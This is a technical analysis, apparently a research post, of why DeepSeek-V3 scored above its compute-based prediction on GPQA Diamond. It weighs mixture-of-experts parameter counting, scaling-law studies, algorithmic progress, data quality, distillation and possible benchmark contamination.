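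MATH Level 5 shows the same tendency. V2.5 scored 46% there, 19 points above that test's line, though Qwen2.5-72B was even further above it.

Adding the earlier DeepSeek models' residuals to V3's prediction gives a rough forecast specific to DeepSeek. Using the residuals of 11 to 14 points from Epoch AI's tests raises the forecast from 34% to between 45% and 48%, and reduces V3's residual to between 9 and 12 points. Using DeepSeek's own scores for both V2.5 and V3 leaves a residual of 15 points. This adjustment relies on one or two closely related models, and we chose it knowing how V3 had turned out. Still, it suggests that roughly half of V3's 23-point residual was an advantage that DeepSeek's models already had by September 2024.

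## What changes if all the model's parameters are counted?

Counting all 671 billion parameters raises DeepSeek-V3's predicted GPQA Diamond score from 34% to 48%. The residual falls from 23 points to 9, and V3's actual score of 57% is well inside the 95% prediction interval. We calculated all the fits in this section from Epoch AI's older table and converted compute into points ourselves.

Counting all parameters gives 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's chips could not have performed that many operations in the declared GPU-hours, so the figure does not measure compute. At best it indicates how much the model can store. It makes sense as a predictor only if parameters that are idle for most tokens still raise the score. Experiments show that these parameters help, but their estimates of how much vary widely.

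### What the idle parameters do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many or all of its feed-forward layers with sets of experts.

Routing also limits how much text each expert trains on. Each token goes to only one in 32 of V3's routed experts, so the average expert trains on about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the routed experts separately from the parameters that work on nearly every token gives:

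routed experts: 6 × 653 billion × 0.46 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

everything else: 6 × 18 billion × 14.8 trillion = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The sum is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3.3 × 10^24 that the standard formula gives with active parameters. The all-parameter count is much higher because it treats every expert as if it had trained on all 14.8 trillion tokens.

Active parameters are the right count for measuring how much compute was used. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a paper on choosing the size and number of experts, adding experts increases compute only negligibly.

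The argument for also counting the inactive parameters is that extra experts improve the model. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, found that routing lowered the loss at every model size they tried, with almost no change in the computation per token. They could predict a model's loss well from its operations per token and total parameters together, but not from a parameter count alone. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reviews later studies and finds that they reach different conclusions, though in all of them total parameters, active parameters or both matter most.

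A simple way to combine the two counts is:

dense-equivalent parameters = active^(1 − w) × total^w

The weight w sets how much the stored parameters matter. Only the active parameters count when w = 0, and all parameters count when w = 1. Setting w = ½ gives the geometric mean of the active and total counts, a popular rule of thumb for the size of a dense model of similar quality. For V3, this is the square root of 37 × 671, or 158 billion parameters.

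### Recounting every model in the fit

Counting all parameters for V3 but only active parameters for the older models is an easy mistake to make. In our fit, it gives a prediction of 47%, with an interval from 27% to 68%. It also makes V3 appear to have used 58 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2. The ratio is about 3 if active parameters are counted for both models, and 5 if all parameters are counted for both.

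Three of the 20 older models are known to be mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI's table gives their active parameters and training tokens. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's full name in the table includes its total parameter count, 236 billion, and DeepSeek-V2 has the same total. The total for DBRX, 132 billion, comes from *Architecture Deep Dive*, a page on a personal website.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Count with active (FLOP) | Count with geometric mean | Count with all |
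|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| DBRX | 36 billion | 132 billion | 2.6 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

We refitted the straight line using each parameter count. We left the figures for the other 17 models unchanged and excluded V3 from every fit.

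| Parameters counted | Points per tenfold increase | R² | Prediction | 95% prediction interval | Residual (points) | Compute-equivalent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10.8 | 0.39 | 34% | 16–52% | +23 | 140 |
| Geometric mean | 12.8 | 0.51 | 41% | 24–58% | +16 | 18 |
| All | 12.7 | 0.56 | 48% | 31–65% | +9 | 5 |

With the geometric mean, Epoch AI's score of 57% for V3 is just inside the interval, and DeepSeek's own 59.1% is just outside it. With all parameters counted, every measured score is well inside.

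The consistent all-parameter fit and the mistaken one differ by only one point, partly by luck. Moving the three older models to the right lowers the line by about 2.6 points at 10^24 FLOP and makes it steeper. These two effects nearly cancel at V3's position, but they would not for a model with a much smaller count.

The all-parameter prediction also depends more on the slope, because V3 is no longer near the middle of the data. Its total parameter count is 1.6 times that of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the sample. The 95% range for the average score rises and widens, from 30–38% to about 41–55%.

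### Why the line fits better

Counting all the parameters raises R² from 0.39 to 0.56, but nearly all of the improvement comes from DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The higher R² is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the total count is the better measure.

Both were about 14 points above the active-parameter line, and after the recount they are only about 3 points above. Any model above a rising line gets closer to it when moved to the right, whatever the reason for the move. The sum of squared residuals over all 20 models falls by 365, and these two models account for 362 of that. DBRX fits worse than before, but small improvements among the other models make up for it.

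The pattern is clearer if we first fit a line to the 17 other models and then see where the three land.

| Model | Distance from the line, active (points) | Geometric mean | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | +16 | +10 | +3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | +16 | +9 | +3 |
| DBRX | −1 | −5 | −8 |

Counting all parameters gives the best fit for DeepSeek's models, but DBRX fits best when we count only its active ones. If we leave out the two DeepSeek models and refit the other 18, counting active parameters fits slightly better than counting all of them, with an R² of 0.56 against 0.53.

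So we can't use the older models to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the developer. DeepSeek may have had better data or training methods than its rivals, and counting all of its models' parameters would then make that advantage look like capacity. DeepSeek's earlier dense model, with 67 billion parameters, was below the line, but the company changed more than the architecture between that model and V2. The evidence may also come from only two distinct models rather than three, because both DeepSeek rows may describe the merged V2.5. Epoch AI's newer table doesn't help because it omits both entries.

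Mixtral 8x7B, from another developer, Mistral, is weak evidence for giving the idle parameters some weight. Epoch AI measured its GPQA Diamond score at 29% but gives no compute estimate, so it is not in the fit. *Architecture Deep Dive* lists 46.7 billion total parameters and about 12.9 billion active ones. To score 29% on the line through the 17 other models, Mixtral would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens if only active parameters count, or 6.5 trillion if they all do. The first figure seems too high, since Llama 3.1 405B, released seven months later, was trained on 15.6 trillion. But the ordinary scatter of scores around the line is enough to change either figure by almost a factor of four.

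The recount also depends on closed models with unknown designs. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, so we left its figure unchanged. In a newsletter issue about the cost of running mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, of which 275 billion are active. Recounting GPT-4 on that assumption multiplies its figure by 6.5. Because GPT-4 scored only 33%, the higher figure makes the fit worse, and R² drops from 0.56 to 0.45. The prediction for V3 falls to 45%, with an interval from 26% to 63%. V3's actual score is still within that interval, but more than half of the apparent improvement in the fit disappears.

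### Clark and colleagues: a small gain for large models

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of comparing models from different developers. Researchers train dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same data and measure how large a dense model has to be to match each mixture-of-experts model.

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, including dense ones, in six sizes with up to 512 experts. They tried three ways of assigning tokens to experts and fitted each with the same formula:

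log(loss) = a × log(N) + b × log(Ê) + c × log(N) × log(Ê) + d

N is the number of active parameters. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that very large numbers bring smaller gains. For the best of the three routing methods, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. The negative a and b mean that larger models and more experts both reduce the loss. The positive c means that adding experts helps less as the model gets larger.

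The paper defines the effective parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model as the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. By our calculation, a model with 128 experts and 5 million active parameters has an effective parameter count of about 50 million, a tenfold gain. With 37 billion active parameters, the same number of experts raises the effective count to only 70 billion.

V3 does not fit the formula exactly, because the main experiments behind it sent each token to a single expert, in every second feed-forward layer. We therefore tried three values for the number of experts. Using 18, V3's ratio of total to active parameters, gives an effective count of 53 billion parameters. Using 32, its ratio of routed experts to chosen ones, gives 58 billion, and using its full set of 256 experts gives 75 billion. V3 would thus be equivalent to a dense model 1.4 to 2.0 times its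 active size.

The formula can also be used to test the geometric mean. Ignoring the adjustment for very large numbers of experts, the weight w on total parameters is about ½ for a model with 40 million active parameters. It falls to a third at 1 billion and a sixth at 37 billion. The geometric mean would therefore be right for very small models but much too high for V3. In the paper's best case, routing stops helping at 937 billion active parameters.

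Those numbers apply only to models trained on 130 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of V3's training text. Clark and colleagues expected that with more training data, routing would keep helping at larger model sizes, so their formula probably understates V3's gain from routing.

### Krajewski and colleagues: a large gain that keeps growing

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) later reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, which is separate from the Apple study by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues. They varied the amount of training text from 16 to 130 billion tokens, and they argue that Clark's result came from keeping it fixed. As the models grew, both dense models and mixtures had too little training for their size, which favors dense models. If developers choose the best amount of text for each model, the advantage of mixtures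 grows with scale.

They also varied granularity (G), or how finely a model divides its experts. With G = 8, each standard expert becomes eight experts of one-eighth the size, and each token goes to eight of them instead of one. The number of active parameters stays the same, but the router has many more combinations to choose from. V3 follows this approach, routing each token to eight small experts.

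From more than 100 training runs, they fitted one formula for mixtures and another for dense models:

mixture loss = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 ÷ G^0.58) ÷ N^0.115 + 30.8 ÷ D^0.147

dense loss = 0.47 + 16.3 ÷ N^0.126 + 26.7 ÷ D^0.127

N is the total number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back, and D is the number of training tokens. In the formula, raising G from 1 to 8 lowers the second term, the loss due to limited model size, by about 7%, as much as nearly doubling the total parameters would. The exponent on D is larger for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, so they gain more from additional text.

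Specialists can also confuse the two parameter counts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes N in the mixture formula as active parameters, although the original paper defines it as total parameters.

According to Krajewski and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and the multiplier passes 40 at 10^25 FLOP. Neither multiplier applies to V3, even though its compute lies between those two levels. The mixture-of-experts models in the paper had 64 times as many expert parameters as they used on each token. Including attention, their total parameter count was about 43 times the active count, while V3's ratio is only 18. The multipliers also assume the best balance of model size and training text for each compute budget. At 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues recommend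 300 billion active parameters and 3 trillion tokens. V3 has far fewer active parameters and was trained on far more text.

We can instead put V3's own size into the formulas, with G = 8, and calculate how large a dense model would need to be to reach the same loss after 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula assumes 43 total parameters for each active one, a higher ratio than V3's, so the answer depends on which of V3's two counts we match. The dense model would need 220 billion parameters if we match the total and about 650 billion if we match the active count, which is 6 to 18 times V3's active size.

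This is a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiment had 3.7 billion total parameters, which implies about 86 million active ones and at most 7 × 10^19 FLOP. V3's training used about 50,000 times as much compute. Much of the estimated advantage comes from the small difference between the two exponents on D, which the researchers measured using no more than 130 billion training tokens.

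### Larger experiments since then

Later researchers have tested bigger models, but none close to V3's size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports on more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) tests models with up to 56 billion total parameters, a twelfth of V3's, and also reports benchmark results, which the 2024 paper did not.

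Newer formulas usually include both total and active parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* and a 2025 paper by Abnar and colleagues each predict loss from these two counts and the number of training tokens, according to the comparison in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*. This supports the point that one parameter count cannot describe a mixture-of-experts model.

Clark and Krajewski disagree about how the gain changes with scale. If adding experts changes only the constants in a scaling law, a mixture keeps roughly the same advantage at every size. If it changes the exponents, the advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger, and extrapolations from small experiments can be badly wrong. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) develops a theory of when adding experts mainly affects the constants. Testing this for V3 would require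 training dense and mixture models on DeepSeek's data at several much larger sizes.

### Where does the geometric mean come from?

We searched for the origin of the geometric-mean rule and found no paper that derives or tests it. It may have spread because it is simple and falls between two counts that both seem extreme. Clark's results support it only for very small models, and Krajewski's formulas put V3 above the rule's estimate.

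Epoch AI's newsletter uses a weighted geometric mean to estimate the size of the dense model that would be equally demanding to run when users want fast answers. Half of the weight goes to the memory that the chips must read, a quarter to the number of layers and a quarter to communication between chips. By this measure, GPT-4 is as demanding to run as a dense model with about 950 billion parameters. The estimate doesn't support the rule of thumb, because how demanding a model is to run doesn't directly indicate how good its answers are.

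### How many tokens per parameter?

The choice of count also determines how much V3's compute needs correcting for overtraining, since the usual recommendation is about 20 tokens per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies that ratio to all 671 billion parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. But its compute estimate for the same run assumes about 38 billion parameters, which is roughly the active count.

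Krajewski and colleagues' results suggest that the recommended amount of training text should be based on active parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion active parameters and roughly 300 billion in total, they recommend training on 138 billion tokens, which is about 20 per active parameter but less than one per total parameter. For larger models, they recommend fewer tokens per active parameter.

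By this standard, V3 needs a large correction at 400 tokens per active parameter, which would enlarge its residual. If all its parameters are counted, the ratio falls to 22 tokens per parameter, and V3 would need almost no correction.

### How much of the residual can routing cover?

To convert these results into benchmark points, we need to know how much a dense model's score rises with compute. We used the line through the 17 models that are not known to be mixtures. It rises 12.8 points per tenfold increase in compute and predicts 32% for V3's active-parameter compute, which leaves a residual of 25 points. The points that routing covers are:

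points covered = 12.8 × log₁₀(dense-equivalent parameters ÷ active parameters)

| Basis | Dense equivalent of V3 | Ratio to active | Points covered | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 37 billion | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Clark and colleagues | 53–75 billion | 1.4–2.0 | 2–4 | 21–23 |
| Geometric mean | 158 billion | 4.3 | 8 | 17 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 220–650 billion | 6–18 | 10–16 | 9–15 |
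| All parameters | 671 billion | 18 | 16 | 9 |

Routing could account for less than a tenth of the residual or nearly two-thirds of it. The range is wide because the experiments give conflicting results for large models, and extrapolating each formula to V3 adds more uncertainty. The experiments also measure loss, which is an imperfect guide to benchmark scores.

The all-parameter row is probably an upper limit. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same tokens, would use every parameter on every token. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) calls the advantage of such a model intuitive, and Krajewski and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts model is unlikely to beat it. The limit applies only to models trained on the same text. With the same compute, a mixture-of-experts model can train on more text than a dense model, and *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* found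 that it can then match the dense model's loss while using less memory.

If the limit holds, at least 9 of the 25 points come from something other than routing, such as better data, better training methods or chance. The typical scatter of the 17 models around their line is about 7 points, so a 9-point gap would not be remarkable for a single model. Clark's formula leaves 21 to 23 points, about three times that scatter.

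## Why did DeepSeek-V3 beat the prediction?

DeepSeek-V3 beat the 20-model line on GPQA Diamond by 23 points, and no single cause accounts for the whole gap. The largest cause we can measure is V3's later release. The 20 models came out almost nine months before V3 on average, and developers' methods improved in between. Adding release dates to the fit raises the prediction from 34% to about 43%, which leaves a gap of about 14 points.

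The most likely sources of those 14 points are better training text, training on other models' answers, and the mixture-of-experts design. Memorized test questions probably contributed little. The low price of the run contributed nothing, because compute is measured in operations, whatever they cost. Below, we convert compute into points ourselves, using the line's slope of 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

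### Nine months of progress

The average release date of the 20 older models is around the start of April 2024, 0.73 years before V3. Suppose the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of r every year. V3's compute was then worth r^0.73 times as much as the same amount in the average older model, and the prediction should rise accordingly:

points added = 10.8 × 0.73 × log₁₀(r)

This adds 3.8 points at a rate of 3 times a year and 14 points at 60 times a year. Covering the whole residual would take a rate of about 900 times a year.

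Fitting the 20 models' scores to both compute and release date gives another estimate, a rise of about 13 points a year at fixed compute (95% range about 2 to 25). The prediction for V3 becomes 43%, with a 95% prediction interval from about 25% to 61%. V3's actual score of 57% falls inside this interval, but it was above the interval in every fit that used active parameters and ignored release dates.

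A gain of 13 points a year means the compute needed for a given score falls roughly 20-fold a year, though 20 models are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Leaving out GPT-4, the oldest model and one with a speculative compute figure, changes the gain by only about one point a year. The extrapolation is the weaker part of the calculation, because V3 came out five months after the newest model in the fit.

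Other models from late 2024 also beat the original line. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in September, scored 12 and 11 points above it. Phi-4, released two weeks before V3, exceeded the line by more than V3 did. Microsoft trained this 14-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. The line predicts 27% for that much compute, and Phi-4 scored 56%.

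### Why published rates differ so much

The most cited rate of progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to parameter count, amount of training text and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is about a threefold reduction each year. For V3, that range corresponds to a gain of 2 to 6 points. The rate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from better post-training.

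It may also be too high for 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer. Most of the rest comes from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes helped more as models grew, so a developer that only scaled up its models would appear to be improving its algorithms. V3 and the 20 older models all came after these changes, so the changes can't explain why V3 did better.

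*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by a self-described non-expert, takes this argument further. It estimates that, apart from those two changes, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That would add only 0.9 points to V3's prediction. The essay counts better training text separately and gives no firm figure for it.

Ho and colleagues got higher rates from more recent models. They first combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each model, then used this formula:

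capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k within three Llama generations, because models of one generation share a training recipe. Holding k fixed, they calculated b for each model and measured how fast it rose among the leading models. Their main estimate is a factor of 6 per year.

The result depends heavily on k, because the less compute helps, the more of the improvement must come from better methods. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their estimates ran from 4 to 30. Their regression on compute and date, which is similar to ours, gave about 20. They warn that it is hard to separate the two effects with such a regression, because leading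 models got bigger over time. This is less of a problem in our small sample, where compute and date are almost uncorrelated.

All these approaches assume that developers have equally good methods at any given time. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI cites an argument that this assumption could bias an estimate in either direction, perhaps by as much as a factor of nine.

The fastest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, the post picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then draws a line through their compute and release dates. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The post's overall estimate for the coming year is 20-fold, with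 an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

This method is sensitive to where each line starts. If an inefficient model reaches a level first, the next ordinary model looks like a large advance. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply more than 200-million-fold progress per year. Critics suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated MIRI's result in this way. Removing those two models lowers the weighted average to 44-fold per year but leaves the median at 16-fold, so they are not the main reason for the high rates.

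MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on a leading model's answers, so catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. DeepSeek was catching up in this sense when it trained V3. But MIRI's lines follow the most efficient model at each capability level, while our line describes an average model.

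| Basis | Fall in required compute per year | Points added for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, learning algorithm only | 1.3 times | 0.9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 3.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6 times | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | 10 times | 7.9 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 9.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 14.0 |

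Recent overviews also give different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

Only one rate in the table, 3 times a year, was available before V3's release. The higher rates rely partly on models from 2025, some of which may have used DeepSeek's published methods. A forecaster in December 2024 who relied on the literature would have raised the prediction by about 4 points, to 37% or 38%. A forecaster who included release dates in a fit to the 20 models would have raised it by more than twice as much.

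### Was V3 on trend?

Commentators disagreed about whether V3 was a normal step or an exceptional one, partly because they compared it with different models.

*DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called V3's performance outstanding and said it took less than a tenth of the training time of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI made the same comparison in an early 2025 newsletter, but argued that V3's improvement, though impressive, was not highly unusual, because the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had been falling by a factor of about three each year.

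That rate is too slow to support the argument. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. If the compute needed to match Llama fell 3-fold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of 1.6 in that time. V3 used 11.5 times less compute than Llama, a reduction that would have taken 2.2 years at that rate. Even at MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year, the expected reduction over five months is less than sixfold. So V3 was well ahead of the trend if Llama was typical for its date. Llama was weak for its compute on several of DeepSeek's base-model tests, but not on GPQA Diamond.

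In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 each year, so a model as good as those two should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper by the time V3 came out. He judged V3 to be worse than them by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about 8 times lower than theirs would be "totally normal".

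Amodei said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 to 50 million, DeepSeek's $5.576 million is roughly a fourth to a ninth as much, which is compatible with his argument. His factor of two does not hold on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI measured 57% for V3 and 55% to 58% for Sonnet. He was thinking of a wider range of tasks, including real-world coding, where he considered Sonnet much better. Amodei also headed a competitor and advocated stricter controls on chip exports to China, so he had an interest in the answer.

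Both views can be right, because they compare V3 with different models. V3 was far more efficient than a typical open-weight model from spring 2024, and clearly more efficient than Llama 3.1 405B. It may have been no more efficient than the best closed models, but their developers have not published the compute figures needed to check.

### Which of DeepSeek's techniques could raise the score?

Amodei's argument is about the cost of training in money, while our residual is the gap between the model's score and the score predicted from its FLOP count. A technique that makes each operation faster or cheaper lowers the cost of a run without changing its FLOP count, so if the model gets the same score, its residual doesn't change.

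DeepSeek's best-known techniques differ in this respect. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* singles out multi-head latent attention, changes to the mixture-of-experts design, and multi-token prediction. The table also lists two others that mainly saved time.

| Technique | What it changes | Can it raise the score per FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory used for earlier tokens | A little, compared with other memory-saving designs |
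| Mixture-of-experts changes | How the model stores and selects parameters | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | What the model learns from each token | Yes |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and cost of each operation | No |
| Computing while data is in transit | Time that chips spend idle | No |

Latent attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. The model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and this store becomes very large for long texts. Earlier methods shrank it by having parts of the attention layer share the same numbers, which lowered quality somewhat. Latent attention compresses the numbers instead. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, successive designs, including latent attention, recovered most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. Latent attention may therefore have given V3 a small advantage over models with cruder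 memory savings, but there is little reason to expect an advantage over a model with full attention. DeepSeek-V2 already used it, so it can't be a new contributor to V3's residual.

In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. This gives the model more to learn from in the same text, with a little extra computation. It could raise the score per FLOP, but we have no estimate of its effect on GPQA Diamond.

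The mixture-of-experts changes include experts that process every token and a new way of spreading tokens evenly among the others. Developers usually keep a few experts from getting all the tokens by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can interfere with learning. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with small adjustments to the router's scores. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that V3's version of the design reduces compute by a factor of about 3, or about 5 points, which is toward the low end of the wide range from the routing experiments.

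Training with 8-bit arithmetic can't explain any of the residual, because at best the lower precision doesn't make the model worse. It let DeepSeek train for longer on the same budget, but the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP already includes that extra training.

Lists of innovations tend to mix those that help a model learn more from each operation with those that only make training more practical. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs the pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and V3, including FlashAttention, which calculates attention with less movement of data, and ZeRO, which divides the training state among many chips. Both make large runs practical, but neither should change what a model learns from a given number of operations. Price trends combine even more influences. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark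 score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but this reflects competition and better hardware as well as better algorithms, and it is the price of running models rather than training them.

### Better training text

The amount of training text doesn't explain why V3 beat the prediction, because the FLOP count already includes the compute spent on every token. If anything, V3's overtraining should have made its compute less effective.

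The quality of the training text is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI's essay on software progress suggests that most of the measured progress in language models may come from data. Developers have moved from loosely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, some of it written by other models and aimed at particular tasks. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The essay argues that a gain that large is hard to attribute to algorithms, since the two designs are not that different.

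*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to separate the causes in a similar comparison. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), faster software (2.5) and better training text (8). In our fit, a factor of 8 would add about 10 points. But GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the developers of our 20 models already used much better text, so V3 probably gained less than that over them from better text.

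V3's uneven results suggest that its training text mattered. DeepSeek says it raised the share of mathematics and code compared with V2's training text, which fits V3's large leads over Llama 3.1 405B in those two subjects. If V3's design had simply made all its compute more effective, the leads would probably have been more even across subjects.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation, since V3 was already ahead as a base model. But DeepSeek did not run GPQA Diamond on its base models, so we can't say how many of the 23 points V3 had before post-training.

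### Learning from other models

A developer can train a model on answers written by a stronger one, which is usually called distillation. The model learns from solutions the stronger model has already found instead of having to find them itself, so a small amount of this text can raise its score considerably.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines several Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 46% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 59.1%, the same score DeepSeek reported for V3. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for such training, which is less than 0.03% of the text used to train V3.

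The 32-billion-parameter model's 16-point gain from distillation is too high an estimate of V3's gain. The distilled model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, while V3 remained an ordinary chat model, and distillation was only one part of V3's post-training. Different organizations also measured the two scores used to calculate the 16-point gain.

Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Across wider sets of tests, it tentatively concluded that a several-fold reduction is possible. A fivefold reduction would correspond to 7.5 points on our line. The larger effect on mathematics fits V3's results, since V3 beat GPT-4o by 16 points on MATH-500.

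Epoch AI notes in its essay on software progress that analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes distilled models look more efficient than they would if it were counted. Adding that compute for a teacher like R1-Zero raises V3's predicted score by only 0.8 points. The teacher's answers may have raised the actual score by much more, but that would be because the teacher's compute was unusually productive, not because there was a lot of it.

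The omission would matter more if DeepSeek had used answers from another company's large model. Adding all of GPT-4's estimated compute to V3's would raise the prediction by about 9 points. That would be unfair to V3, because many developers could use GPT-4's answers and our fit doesn't add GPT-4's compute to any of their models. Some of the older chat models in the fit probably learned from such answers, so using them could contribute to the residual only to the extent that V3 differed from those models.

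We have no good evidence about which outside models V3 learned from. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers, but the accusation came well after V3 and doesn't establish what DeepSeek did in 2024. Amodei takes no position on distillation in his essay. Web pages also contain a lot of text written by chatbots, so a developer can train on it unintentionally.

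### Had V3 seen the questions?

GPQA came out in November 2023, a year before V3's training run, so copies of its questions could have been in the training text. V3 would have had to memorize the answers to about 70 of the 198 questions, a third of the test, to rise from the predicted 34% to 57% by memory alone. A model that relied on memory that much should do much worse on new questions. METR found no such drop on paraphrased questions or on its small unpublished set, though a set that small can't rule out that memorization added a few points.

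Results on newer problems support this. DeepSeek tested the chat model on LiveCodeBench, using programming-contest problems published between August and November 2024. V3 scored 40.5% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 28.4%. According to Amodei, V3 was trained in November and December, so its pre-training text could have included these problems only if DeepSeek kept collecting text until shortly before the run. V3's lead over Llama on these problems is about as large as its lead on MATH, whose problems have been public since 2021.

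One comparison, however, could be a sign of memorization. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, an exam whose solutions were online months before the training run, but only 16% on the practice exams that Epoch AI uses, which appeared as a benchmark a week before V3's release. The drop could also mean that the practice exams are harder, and AIME 2024 has so few questions that its score is imprecise. We used neither score in our fit.

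Ho and colleagues tested more generally whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates from reported benchmarks were slightly higher, by about a sixth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this result is an average over many developers, with no separate result for V3, and it covers only benchmarks created since 2024, which excludes GPQA.

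The older models also had opportunities to learn the questions, so contamination affects the residual only if V3 learned more of them. Some older models surely had less opportunity, since Llama 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came out before GPQA existed. Part of the rise in scores with release date could therefore come from leaked questions instead of better methods.

### V3 was chosen because it did well

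Analysts study V3 because it scored so high for its compute, and a model chosen for that reason will usually make the fit look less accurate than it is.

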